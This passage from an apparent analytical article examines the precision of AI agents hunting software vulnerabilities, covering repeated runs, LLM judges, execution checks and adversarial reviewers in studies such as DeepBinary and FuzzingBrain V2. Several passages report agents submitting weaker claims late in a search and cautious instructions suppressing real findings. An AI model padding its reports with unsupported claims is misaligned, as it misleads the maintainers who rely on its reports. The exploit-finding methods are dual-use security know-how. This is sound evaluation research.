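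False reports accumulate over repeated runs. At 28 per 100 runs, 36 runs produce about 10 false reports. At the same rate, 299 runs on the larger input would produce about 84. If every 100 runs on that input instead produced two true reports, with 50 false reports for each true one, 299 runs would produce about 300 false reports.

These estimates are rough because p is uncertain. The confidence interval for 8 finds in 100 gives a range of 19 to about 85 runs, and the interval for 1 find in 100 gives a range of 54 to about 12,000. When the flaw is unknown, a searcher can't measure p beforehand and so can't tell how many runs are enough.

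The value of p also depends on the flaw, the model and the prompt. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on several known flaws, with three runs each. Both models succeeded every time on FreeBSD and Botan, a cryptography library. On a flaw in OpenBSD, Claude succeeded three times and GPT-5.4 never did. Three failures do not prove that p is zero, but more runs help only if it is above zero. If a model has a 16% chance per run of finding each flaw in one half of a set and no chance of finding those in the other half, its average p is 8%, but it will miss the second half however many times it is run.

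### When new runs stop finding new bugs

A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, so repeated runs eventually stop revealing new ones. Whether they also stop producing new false reports depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes.

Suppose there is one real flaw, each run has an 8% chance of finding it, and each run produces 0.28 false reports on average. The table compares two cases. In the first, every false report is different. In the second, the model keeps making the same five mistakes, so a reviewer who merges identical reports has to reject each mistake only once.

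| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | False reports, all different | Precision | False reports, five mistakes | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 | 22% | 0.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 57% | 2.8 | 17% | 2.2 | 21% |
| 36 | 95% | 10 | 9% | 4.4 | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 28 | 3% | 5.0 | 17% |

Precision here is the expected number of real flaws found divided by the expected number of distinct reports. If the false reports are all different, going from 36 to 100 runs adds 18 false reports but almost no chance of finding anything new. Heelan didn't say how many of the 28 false positives were repeats. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes a similar pattern within single long runs by hacking agents, where false positives kept accumulating as real finds levelled off.

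A larger experiment suggests that real scans fall somewhere between the two cases. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used rules derived from past vulnerabilities to pick out 8,115 places in Pillow, a Python image library, and had GPT-5 mini judge all of them in each of ten runs. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Of the 243 distinct findings across the ten runs, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, the second run added 32 new findings and the third added 18. The researchers estimated that the total would level off at around 302 with more runs.

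They didn't check the Pillow findings by running the code, so nobody knows how many were real. When their system attempted this for 2,125 findings from other projects, it rejected about half. Many of the Pillow findings are therefore probably false too. If so, false reports also repeat and level off, at least when the model answers narrow questions about fixed places in the code. Such questions leave less room for new mistakes than an open-ended search does.

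Repeated runs also could not find flaws that never reached the model. The Pillow version contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but the rules and an early filter passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

### What agreement between runs shows

One way to reduce the number of reports is to keep only those that appear in several runs. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the findings with those of Snyk Code, a conventional scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once. So 86% of the findings that appeared in all five runs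 matched the scanner's.

The gap partly results from how Tal and colleagues counted. A finding counted as a match if it had the right type of flaw, but an unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if it named the same file and line again. The reference is also a product of Snyk, where the researchers work, and doesn't list all the real flaws.

Two cases from the same study show how agreement between runs can mislead. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. But the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and this one was probably real.

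Agreement between runs is evidence only if false claims recur less often than true ones. Suppose that a run reports a certain real flaw with probability p and makes a certain mistake with probability q. If k independent runs make the same claim, they multiply the odds that it is true by (p/q)^k. With p at 90% and q at 10%, three matching runs multiply the odds by 729. If the model also misreads the code in the same way 90% of the time, the odds don't change.

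Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer on general question tests, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It didn't test bug hunting, but the same problem appeared in the FreeBSD example, where several models made the same false claim about negative lengths.

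Requiring agreement between runs also discards rare finds. If each run has an 8% chance of reporting a flaw, the chance that at least two of five runs report it is about 5%. If each run has a 1% chance, it is 0.1%. In Heelan's larger test, o3 found the Kerberos flaw in only one of 100 runs and, if Willison's count is right, the new flaw in only one as well. A rule that discarded claims made only once would have removed both.

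### Reading the reports or reading the code

Another commenter in the Lemmy discussion, drspod, objected that Heelan would have found the second flaw anyway if he had spent the same time on the code instead of on hundreds of incorrect reports. This is plausible, since Heelan had found the first flaw by hand and the second involves the same record, but he had already been auditing ksmbd and had missed the second one.

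Heelan didn't publish how long either task took, so the objection can't be settled. At ten minutes per report, 50 false reports would take a little over eight hours to check. An expert could read a lot of code in that time, though perhaps not all 12,000 lines carefully enough to notice a timing problem between two threads.

In the comments under the original post, Heelan made a more general argument to a different critic, saying that it doesn't matter if a model produces "99% nonsense" when there is a reliable way to verify results, because the nonsense can be filtered out. Heelan compared this to fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, nearly all of them useless, and keeps the ones that make it fail.

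The argument is sound, but the base rate matters here too. When 99 of 100 reports are false, a checker that wrongly passes 10% of the false ones leaves about ten false reports for each true one. More runs do not improve this ratio. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the same problem in programming tasks, where a model keeps trying until its code passes a set of tests. Incomplete tests let some wrong programs through, and extra attempts can't lower that error rate. When the study counted the harm from accepting wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

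Some tasks have a reliable check. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for a flaw in a JavaScript interpreter, and they produced more than 40 that worked. Running an exploit shows whether it works, for example by opening a command line on the target, so failed attempts use computing time but little human attention. In the o3 experiment, Heelan checked the reports himself by reading them one at a time.

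### Slice: finding the Kerberos flaw with less noise

Later in 2025, the developer noperator, in *slice*, set out to find the Kerberos flaw again with fewer false positives. The tool, Slice, first uses conventional analysis to pick out suspicious code, then has language models examine it. It covered ksmbd's whole directory, about 26,400 lines in 58 files, and worked in four steps:

1. A deliberately broad query in CodeQL, the rule-based scanner, listed every place where the code might release an object and then use it. This gave 1,722 candidates.
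2. Slice kept those in which the two functions involved were linked by a chain of calls no more than three deep. This left 217, and Slice added the source code for each.
3. GPT-5 mini checked whether the use could really follow the release and whether both concerned the same object. This left 9.
4. GPT-5 examined those in depth, including whether an attacker could exploit them. This left 1, the Kerberos flaw.

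The run took about seven minutes and cost $3.39. noperator repeated it ten times, and every run found the flaw, at an average cost of $3.35 per run. One run also reported a second candidate, which noperator had not yet reviewed. At least 10 of the 11 reports were therefore correct, compared with 8 of 36 in Heelan's smaller test.

Part of the improvement probably came from the newer models. noperator didn't run o3 in Slice or give GPT-5 Heelan's original prompt, so the effect of the models can't be separated from the effect of Slice. noperator also knew which flaw the query had to find. After CodeQL's built-in queries missed it, noperator wrote a broader query and checked that the results included the flaw. The ten runs repeated only the language-model steps, on a list already known to contain the flaw. The models sorted this list consistently, but the runs don't measure how often Slice would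 find an unknown flaw.

None of the ten runs reported the logoff flaw. Slice probably couldn't have found it in this set-up, because the second step, which removed 1,505 candidates, keeps only those with a chain of calls between the function that releases the memory and the one that uses it. In the logoff flaw, those functions run in separate threads and neither needs to call the other.

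## Precision measured without hints or an answer key

In the ksmbd experiments, Heelan and noperator could tell whether a report described the Kerberos flaw because they already knew where it was. A search for unknown flaws has no such answer key, so a report that matches no known flaw may be wrong or may describe a new one. For example, o3's report of the logoff flaw matched no known flaw but was correct.

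Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring only recall. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) counts how many known vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs, hired testers and in-house engineers an agent finds. It gives no precision figures because those would require other data, such as labeled findings on code with no known vulnerabilities. To measure precision, researchers can compare the findings with an incomplete list of known vulnerabilities or check every report individually.

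### Comparing findings with a list

VulnBench 2.0, the October 2026 successor to Snyk's JavaScript test of repeated runs, uses a list of known vulnerabilities. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Snyk Code and several AI tools on 20 open-source web applications containing 108 listed vulnerabilities. Some came from deliberately vulnerable applications, and the researchers planted the others with the help of an AI coding assistant. They confirmed each one with a working exploit.

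The AI tools received no information about the flaws. A finding matched only if it named the right type of flaw. In most cases it also had to point to within two lines of both the place where the attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation that the data reaches. The table shows three of the nine configurations.

| Tool | Findings | Matches | Precision against the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
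| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 114 | 85 | 75% |
| Snyk Code | 425 | 89 | 21% |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 267 | 34 | 13% |

These percentages are lower bounds. If all the unmatched findings were real, each tool's precision would be 100%, so the table doesn't show which tool is most precise.

A finding that doesn't match the list can still be correct. Of Snyk Code's 336 unmatched findings, 87% concerned types of flaw that the list doesn't cover, including 195 reports of passwords or other credentials written into the code. When only the covered types are counted, Snyk Code's precision is 69% and Claude Code's is 81%. Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, often pointed to the start of a function when the dangerous call was a few lines further down. If naming the right file had been enough, it would have had 80 matches instead of 34 and a precision of 30%.

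Other unmatched findings were new discoveries. Tal and colleagues reviewed 15 groups of findings that at least three configurations had reported and Snyk Code had not. They judged 13 to be real, one borderline and one intended behavior. Eight of the 13 differed from everything on the list. They set one aside because Snyk Code had reported its underlying cause, and reproduced the other seven in the running applications.

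The review covered only claims on which several tools agreed, so its rate of 13 real findings in 15 can't be applied to all unmatched findings. Counting the new flaws may also raise any one tool's precision only slightly. The three Claude Code configurations together reported six of the seven new flaws. If the Opus 5 configuration in the table reported all six, its precision would rise from 75% to 80%, and 23 of its findings would still have no match.

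Tal and colleagues also tested whether cautious instructions improve precision, a question that Heelan's o3 experiment left open. Claude Code's built-in security review includes instructions to leave out denial-of-service flaws and to report two other types only when extremely confident. When they replaced these instructions with a general audit prompt, Opus 5 matched 93 of 105 vulnerabilities instead of 83, while precision fell only from 74.8% to 73.2%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the cautious instructions mainly suppressed real findings.

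All the researchers work for Snyk, whose scanner had the highest recall in the main test. Its lead over Claude Code with Opus 5 was not statistically significant.

### How DeepBinary checks each report

Kim and colleagues took the other approach in DeepBinary, their Windows benchmark. Its 12 targets are parts of the Windows 11 kernel as of December 9, 2025, and range from 1,097 to 34,984 functions. Some read files and disk images, and others handle network traffic or requests from programs on the same machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the agents study the compiled program with a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into a more readable form.

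A search works as follows:

1. The prompt names the target and the version of Windows, and asks for every valid, unique crash. It doesn't suggest a type of flaw or a place to start.
2. The agent gets two virtual machines with no internet access. It runs experiments on one as an ordinary user and inspects that machine's kernel from the other. It keeps working until it has produced 3 million output tokens, which takes about a day on average.
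3. For each bug it claims, the agent submits a proof of concept, scripts to build and run it, and an explanation of the cause.
4. The automated judge rebuilds the proof of concept and runs it on four fresh pairs of machines, for up to three minutes each. For all but one target, two of the four runs use a Windows testing tool that halts the system as soon as a driver does something illegal. One crash in four runs is enough.
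5. GPT-6 Sol reads the explanation and the crash records, but not the code of the proof of concept. It decides whether the explanation fits the crash, whether the report repeats an earlier one and how serious the bug is.

Requiring a crash still narrows the search somewhat. A flaw that leaks data without crashing the kernel doesn't count, and an agent that suspects a flaw but can't trigger it has nothing valid to submit.

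When each proof was run four times, 62 of the 248 unique bugs crashed the kernel in at least one run but not all four. With a single run per report, the judge would have rejected about 11% of the reports it accepted.

### How reliable the judge is

A model acting as judge can make mistakes, so Kim and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-6 Sol, on cases with known answers. They took 30 real crashes and attached a deliberately wrong explanation to each. Ten explanations blamed a different flaw in the same component, ten blamed another component, and ten put the error at a step that didn't fit the crash. GPT-6 Sol judged each report nine times and rejected it every time. It also accepted all 30 genuine reports in a separate set.

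Claude Opus 5 made four errors in its 270 judgments of the wrong explanations. A version of Sol that could investigate with a disassembler made five, each time because it had noticed a real flaw other than the one in the report. Letting the judge investigate took about 49 times as many input tokens and didn't help.

The researchers tested the handling of duplicates on 48 reports of ten bugs that Microsoft had already patched. Sol recognized every duplicate. A simpler method, comparing the lists of functions that were running at the crash, would have counted 20 bugs instead of ten. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), another benchmark that names no target bug, uses a related method, counting distinct crash signatures. This requires no model as judge, but the number of signatures may differ from the number of bugs.

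The perfect scores warrant some caution. The judge made no errors on 30 wrong explanations, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and judging the same 30 again adds little information. The researchers also wrote the wrong explanations themselves, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. They did not test whether the judge would wrongly merge two different bugs with similar crashes. Sol was also both the judge and the most successful contestant. However, when people reviewed the verdicts in the main experiment, they overturned only one of 277 acceptances.

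Few verdicts on validity depended on the model's judgment. Only one of the 58 rejected reports failed because its explanation didn't fit its crash. This may be because agents with a debugger rarely misunderstand a crash they caused, or because some subtler mistakes got past both the judge and the reviewers.

### Results for seven models

Each of the seven models searched each target once. The table breaks down their 334 reports by model. The last column shows precision if bugs that only cause a crash count as invalid, as many would under curl's rules.

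| Model | Reports | Unique bugs | Precision | Cost per unique bug | Precision without crash-only bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | 86% | $175 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | 84% | $37 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | 79% | $11 | 54% |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | 60% | $165 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | 57% | $23 | 29% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | 50% | $386 | 27% |
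| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | 47% | $165 | 28% |
| All | 334 | 248 | 74% | $105 | 53% |

The costs are model fees at list prices and exclude the judge and the virtual machines. Some models produced so few reports that chance could explain part of the differences. For example, Luna's 4 out of 7 is compatible with a true precision from about 25% to 84%.

Sol and Opus 5, the better models, submitted 31 reports that added no new bug, but 20 of these were duplicates. About 95% of all their reports described something real. The other five models submitted 55 reports that added no new bug, and 47 of these failed validation. Only 64% of all their reports described something real.

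Some of the failed reports may still describe real bugs. All three of Opus 5's failed reports lacked a required file. Ten of Kimi K3's reports ran out of build time, and if the kernel crashes they claimed are real, Kimi's precision would be 81% instead of the measured 50%.

The same caution applies to announcements of large numbers of finds. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced about 1,726 of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. That is about 75%, but the other 582 may include real flaws that are hard to trigger.

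The count of 248 includes each bug once for every model that found it. A team that pooled the reports of all seven models would therefore see more duplicates and lower precision. Kim and colleagues merged findings across models only for bugs that still crashed Windows nine months later, which reduced 110 findings to 70 distinct bugs.

Those 110 findings also show how much an incomplete answer key can distort precision. The researchers had compiled a list of 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in the targets between January and September 2026. If they had used this list as the answer key, the 110 findings that still worked in September would have counted as false, and precision would have been at most 41% instead of 74%. Not all of the 110 matter for security, since 50 only cause a crash.

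The list also gives a rough idea of what the models missed. Together, the seven models found bugs matching 58 of the 228 fixes, or 25%, and Sol alone accounted for 37 of those.

### Precision as the search goes on

Precision can change a lot during a search, and a single figure for the whole search can hide this. Kim and colleagues divided each search into three parts of 1 million output tokens each. The table shows new bugs as a share of reports for two models, pooled across the 12 targets. It also shows the number of new bugs for Sol.

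| Part of the search | Grok 4.7 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Sol, new bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First million tokens | 18 of 18 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 51 |
| Second million | 6 of 12 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 22 |
| Third million | 1 of 12 (8%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 43 |

Grok's precision was 60% overall, but it was much higher early in the search than later. All 18 reports from the first million tokens were real bugs. The rest of the search added 24 reports, which included only seven new bugs.

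The published totals imply that at least ten of Grok's 17 unsuccessful reports failed validation and no more than seven were duplicates. Grok seems to have kept submitting weaker claims as good ones became harder to find. This may be partly because the set-up kept each agent working until the budget ran out. An agent that could stop when it had nothing left to report might have had better precision.

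Sol kept finding new bugs late in its search. It found 43 in the last third, more than Grok found in its entire search. The study doesn't report precision for each part of Sol's search, but only 22 of Sol's 138 reports added no new bug. Even if all 22 came in the last third, precision there would still be 66%. In the last third of their searches, Opus 5 found another 14 bugs and Kimi K3 found eight of its 15.

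No single budget marks the point where a search stops being worthwhile. The precision of recent reports is a better guide than overall precision, but it isn't foolproof. The number of bugs Sol found fell by more than half in the second million tokens, then nearly doubled in the third, so stopping at the first decline would have missed 43 bugs.

The targets also matter. Three components that read disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 unique bugs, including 99 of Sol's 116. In those three, the models found bugs in 33 of every 1,000 functions that at least one model had inspected, compared with about three per 1,000 in the other nine. These rates count only the bugs that the models found, so they aren't true base rates, but they suggest that buggy code was much easier to come across in those three components. Sol might have stopped finding new bugs sooner in software with fewer flaws.

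### High precision with few finds

Precision can also rise when a search finds fewer bugs. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave Sol 2 million output tokens per target and removed some of its tools. With the usual disassembler, Sol found an average of 70 unique bugs across the 12 targets. Without the names of functions and data in the compiled code, it found 44, and precision was 92%. Without the disassembler's server, it found only 23 (67% fewer than with the usual disassembler), but every report described a valid and unique bug.

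Without the disassembler, Sol could still read some machine code through the debugger. It ran more experiments, but they produced one crash per 100 instead of 2.7. It found nothing in half of the searches. In the others, the first report typically came after 651,000 tokens, compared with 160,000 when it had the disassembler.

The drop in finds is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in precision is less certain, because 23 correct reports out of 23 are compatible with a true precision of about 85%, close to Sol's 84% in the main experiment. But ranking the set-ups by precision alone would have put the weakest one first.

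In Semgrep's June 2026 test, too, systems with similar precision differed widely in thoroughness, and one had more than three times the recall of the other two. That system was Semgrep's own product, which chose the code for Claude Opus 4.8 to examine and had a precision of 69.4% and a recall of 43.5%. The same model with only a detailed prompt had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 12.6%. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, had a precision of 63.6% and a recall of 12.2%. Each real finding cost $72.55 with Claude Security and $0.62 with Semgrep's product. Semgrep ran this comparison to promote that product, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation.

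### Semgrep's 2025 study

The precision figures from 2025 were much lower. In Semgrep's September 2025 study, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had a precision of 14%, and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini had 18% (21 valid findings out of 115). The tools searched 11 large, actively maintained Python web applications. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running software.

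Precision varied widely with the type of flaw. Claude Code did best on missing permission checks that let one user reach another user's data, where 13 of its 59 findings were valid. For SQL injection, 2 of its 38 findings were valid. Codex had 8 valid findings out of 17 for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. None of its 28 findings were valid for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

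Precision also varied by application. In one application, all ten of Claude Code's reports about missing permission checks were valid. If those ten are among the 13 valid reports in the overall count, only 3 of the 49 reports (6%) on the other applications were valid. Averages like 14% can therefore depend heavily on which programs a study includes.

The prompt probably added to the false reports. Semgrep ran a separate search for each of six types of flaw in each application, or 66 searches per tool. Every prompt said that someone had reported several flaws of that type in the code and asked the model to find them all, which can lead to extra false alarms. Claude Code had only 46 valid findings, so at least 20 of its searches produced none, even though the prompt had said there were several flaws to find.

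Precision also depended on how Semgrep checked the findings. Many of Claude Code's reports about missing permission checks looked convincing when read, but precision fell considerably once the researchers tested them, so a study that relied on reading alone would have published a higher figure. Semgrep also counted a report as false if it recommended a harmless improvement to code that was already safe, such as a stricter way of writing a database query.

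Results varied between identical runs. In one application, three runs with the same prompt produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which overlapped only partly. Further runs eventually produced the same findings again. The main figures come from one run per search, so the 14% and 18% would probably have been somewhat different if the searches had been repeated.

Newer models are certainly better, but the sixfold gap between these figures and Sol's 84% in DeepBinary a year later doesn't show how much precision improved, because the two studies measured different things. Semgrep counted every claim a model wrote down, while DeepBinary counted only what an agent chose to submit after testing its ideas. Sol ran 13,283 experiments and caused 431 crashes to produce its 138 reports, so most of its wrong guesses never reached the judge. Semgrep's tools could have run tests too, but the prompt asked them only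 to explain each flaw and perhaps give a clue about how to trigger it.

The types of flaw also differ. DeepBinary's rule suits memory errors in a kernel, but a missing permission check on a website doesn't cause a crash, so probably none of the 67 valid findings in Semgrep's study would have counted under that rule.

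## Filtering candidates by running them and by arguing against them

Filtering means dropping candidates before they become reports, as Sol did in DeepBinary when an experiment failed. A filter can be a test that runs the code, a second model that looks for mistakes, or a person.

### What a filter does to the odds

A filter has two pass rates, one for true candidates and one for false ones. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by the first rate divided by the second.

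Suppose a search produces one true candidate for every 50 false ones. A reviewer model passes 90% of the true candidates and 10% of the false ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 9. On average, the filter leaves 0.9 true candidates and 5 false ones, which raises precision from 2% to 15%. The table shows what other filters would do with the same 51 candidates.

| Filter | True candidates left | False candidates left | Precision |
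|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| One reviewer | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.81 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Two reviewers with identical errors | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |
| One test | 0.8 | 0.25 | 76% |
| One reviewer, then the test | 0.72 | 0.025 | 97% |

A second reviewer helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, although the pair keeps only 81% of the real bugs. It adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes. Real pairs probably fall in between. If the second reviewer passes half of the five false candidates that got past the first, instead of a tenth, precision is 24%.

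The test in the table passes 80% of true candidates, fewer than the reviewer does, but only 0.5% of false ones, so passing it multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 160. As with a detector's false alarm rate, the pass rate for false candidates has the greatest effect on precision.

The order of independent filters doesn't affect the final mix, but it does affect the amount of work. Testing all 51 candidates means trying to build 51 attacks. If the reviewer goes first, only about six candidates need a test, but the reviewer rejects one real bug in ten before testing begins.

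Such losses are easy to overlook. Maintainers notice false reports, but nobody notices a real flaw that a filter discarded.

### Crashes and planted secrets

The usual test for memory errors is a sanitizer crash. AddressSanitizer catches use-after-frees and out-of-bounds reads and writes, MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialized memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches errors such as integer overflows.

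Running candidates filters out most false ones, because a persuasive explanation can't make sound code crash. The main exception is an input that triggers a different real bug, as happened in CyberGym. DeepBinary's judge therefore also compares the explanation with the crash.

Web flaws seldom crash anything, but a planted secret can provide evidence of a flaw instead. The tester puts a long random string somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to read. For SQL injection, this could be a database table that the application never displays; for path traversal, a file outside the permitted folder; and for a missing permission check, another user's private record. The AI then attacks the running application and has to return the string. Guessing a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits is practically impossible, so a correct answer shows that the AI got to the data somehow.

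The AI must have only the access an outside attacker would have, because if it can open the server's configuration files, it may copy the secret from there. The tester also has to confirm that the account used in the attack has no legitimate access to the secret. Using a new secret string for each run stops the AI from reusing an old answer.

Running a candidate and arguing against it both shift work from the reader of a report to its sender. GitHub's bounty program now requires a working proof of concept with each submission, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

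### FuzzingBrain V2

A reliable test at the end of a search makes it reasonable to be less strict at the beginning. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, describe a system designed this way. It runs on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each project in OSS-Fuzz comes with harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to one part of the software. The system works as follows:

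1. A model reads a harness and divides the code it can reach into features, such as the parsing of one part of an image file.
2. Another model reads the functions one at a time and lists anything suspicious, with instructions to report liberally. It describes each location by its place in the program's logic, because models often get line numbers wrong.
3. A cheaper model merges duplicates.
4. A verifier traces the surrounding code. It discards a candidate only if it is certain that the candidate is false, and corrects the description if the location is right but the explanation is wrong.
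5. A model writes short programs that generate inputs meant to trigger the flaw. If several attempts fail, it can see which functions actually ran. Meanwhile, a fuzzer makes random changes to the failed inputs.
6. A candidate becomes a report only when an input sets off a sanitizer.

Even discarded candidates remain in use, as the system turns them into starting inputs for a fuzzer that runs in the background.

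Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 40 known vulnerabilities in 12 C and C++ projects, taken from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a US government contest for automated bug finding. The system found 36. The contest's winning team had found 29 of the same 40, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 found 26 with some human guidance.

The search produced 1,277 candidates, of which 1,030 were unique. The verifier passed 96 of these, including candidates for 35 of the 36 flaws that the system eventually found. It wrongly discarded the candidate for the other flaw, but the background fuzzer found that flaw from an input based on the discarded candidate. If the other 61 candidates that passed were all false, the verifier raised precision from about 3% to 36%, and the crash test then removed those 61.

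Besides improving precision, the verifier helped the system find more flaws. When the researchers removed it, the system found only 30, because it spent its time trying to trigger false candidates. For tasks that involved a recent code change, the average time per successful find rose from 12 minutes to 38. Most scans of whole programs ran out of time. The version without the verifier did find one flaw that the full system had missed.

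Most of the false candidates came from two long searches. In systemd, a set of core programs for Linux, the system found three flaws in its first 14 candidates, then generated another 473 without finding the fourth. In another project, it found four flaws in its first 22 candidates, then generated 416 more without finding the fifth. These two searches took 41% of the $1,786 spent on models. The crash test kept the surplus candidates away from human readers, but checking them still cost money.

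The system had substantial hints when it made the 36 finds. Half of the tasks included the code change that had introduced the flaw. In every task, the researchers also gave the system the harness and sanitizer that could reveal the flaw, whereas the contest teams had to cover many combinations. In an open-ended search, the system would have to try far more combinations and would probably generate many more false candidates.

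Sheng and colleagues also ran the system on current open-source software. In the abstract, they report 29 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed by maintainers, with two CVE numbers assigned. The introduction lists 41 in 19 projects, which may be a later count.

### Where execution checks go wrong

Sheng and colleagues define a code location as vulnerable if some input makes the program crash there every time. Every report that passes this test is therefore valid, so precision is perfect by definition. But maintainers may not consider every such crash a vulnerability. The team's list of finds, FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, includes null dereferences and two inputs that make Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, run out of memory. The maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, published a security advisory for one of the null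 dereferences. curl's maintainers would treat most such crashes as ordinary bugs.

The definition also excludes timing-dependent flaws, such as the ksmbd logoff flaw, because the same input may cause a crash in one run but not the next. It would have excluded a quarter of the unique bugs in DeepBinary, because those bugs crashed in only some runs.

Many flaws never cause a crash. A server that is running normally may send one user's data to another, or reveal a key through small differences in its response time. A tester can detect the first flaw with a planted secret if they think to put it in the right place. Detecting the second requires repeated measurements and a judgment about whether the difference is large enough to exploit. A system that accepts only crashes as evidence will miss both, however many candidates its models produce.

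The test set-up can also be unrealistic. A harness calls part of a program directly and may pass it values that the full program would reject earlier. The resulting crash is real, but no attacker can cause it. A test that runs the attack from an administrator's account has a similar problem.

Some of these errors come from not knowing what the software is supposed to do. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub's Security Lab describes how the team's agents list each component and entry point, usually with its intended purpose, before looking for flaws. A function may be meant to run commands. It is an exploitable vulnerability only if that behavior is unintended and untrusted data can reach it, and a test that shows a command running doesn't establish either condition.

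A proof of concept can also measure its own behavior instead of the target's. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from wolfSSL, a cryptography library. A proof of concept was supposed to detect information leaking from the library's handling of a nonce, a number meant for a single use. The program also computed a nonce itself and detected that computation, so it seemed to confirm a leak it had not observed in wolfSSL. Agarwal responded with a rule that proofs must measure the target's behavior. Running the proof against a version of the library without the suspected flaw can also catch this mistake, since a proof that still succeeds there is measuring something else.

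### Reviewers that try to refute each claim

The wolfSSL case came from a larger experiment in filtering candidates by arguing against them. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Agarwal worked alone, alongside a full-time job, using a model subscription that cost about $250.

The method assumes that a model asked to assess a claim tends to agree with it, so it tells some of the reviewers to refute the claim. In its final form, it works like this:

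1. At least three agents search different parts of the code. Each starts with different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of recently changed code, and must explain why its own candidates might not be exploitable.
2. In Stage A, one agent argues that a candidate is a vulnerability and two try to refute it. The critics see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. A refutation based on the code is enough to reject the candidate.
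3. Stage B has two advocates and three critics. One critic gets all the material gathered so far, another gets only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
4. In Stage C, an agent tests the claim by running the code. Other agents then challenge the severity score, which they lowered in eight of nine cases.
5. In Stage D, a model from a different company reviews a short summary. The main agents were versions of Claude, and OpenAI's Codex served as the outside critic in at least one search.

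A person reviews whatever survives and can also rescue a rejected candidate.

The process rejected about 135 of about 171 security candidates, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63%, and Stage B about 42% of the rest. These rounded rates account for nearly all the rejections, yet Agarwal also credits the outside model with about five. Some of the searches in these totals ran before the stages existed in this form, and Agarwal assigned their rejections to stages afterwards, which may explain the mismatch. Two later searches, of wolfSSL and the color-management library lcms2, used the settled version of the process and rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

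A filter that discarded 79% of candidates at random would have the same rejection rate, so the rate doesn't measure how well the filter separates true from false. What happened to the 36 or so survivors is better evidence. Agarwal lists four vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and eight other security-related fixes that maintainers merged, including one for a memory leak in a function that prints a help message. These twelve are about a third of the survivors. Other survivors were still awaiting a decision, so a third is a lower bound on precision. The paper's headline total of "36+ outcomes" is a different count, which includes corrections to the C++ standard and compiler bugs.

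### Unanimous reviewers, wrong in both directions

Agarwal's most instructive failure involved OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The agents reported a Bleichenbacher padding oracle in its code for encrypted messages. To exploit this kind of flaw, an attacker who has intercepted a message sends many altered copies to a system that can decrypt it. If the system responds differently depending on whether the decrypted data has the correct padding (filler in a fixed format), the attacker can gradually work out the message's contents.

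Ten reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed the reported flaw. Then an agent with no knowledge of the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart.

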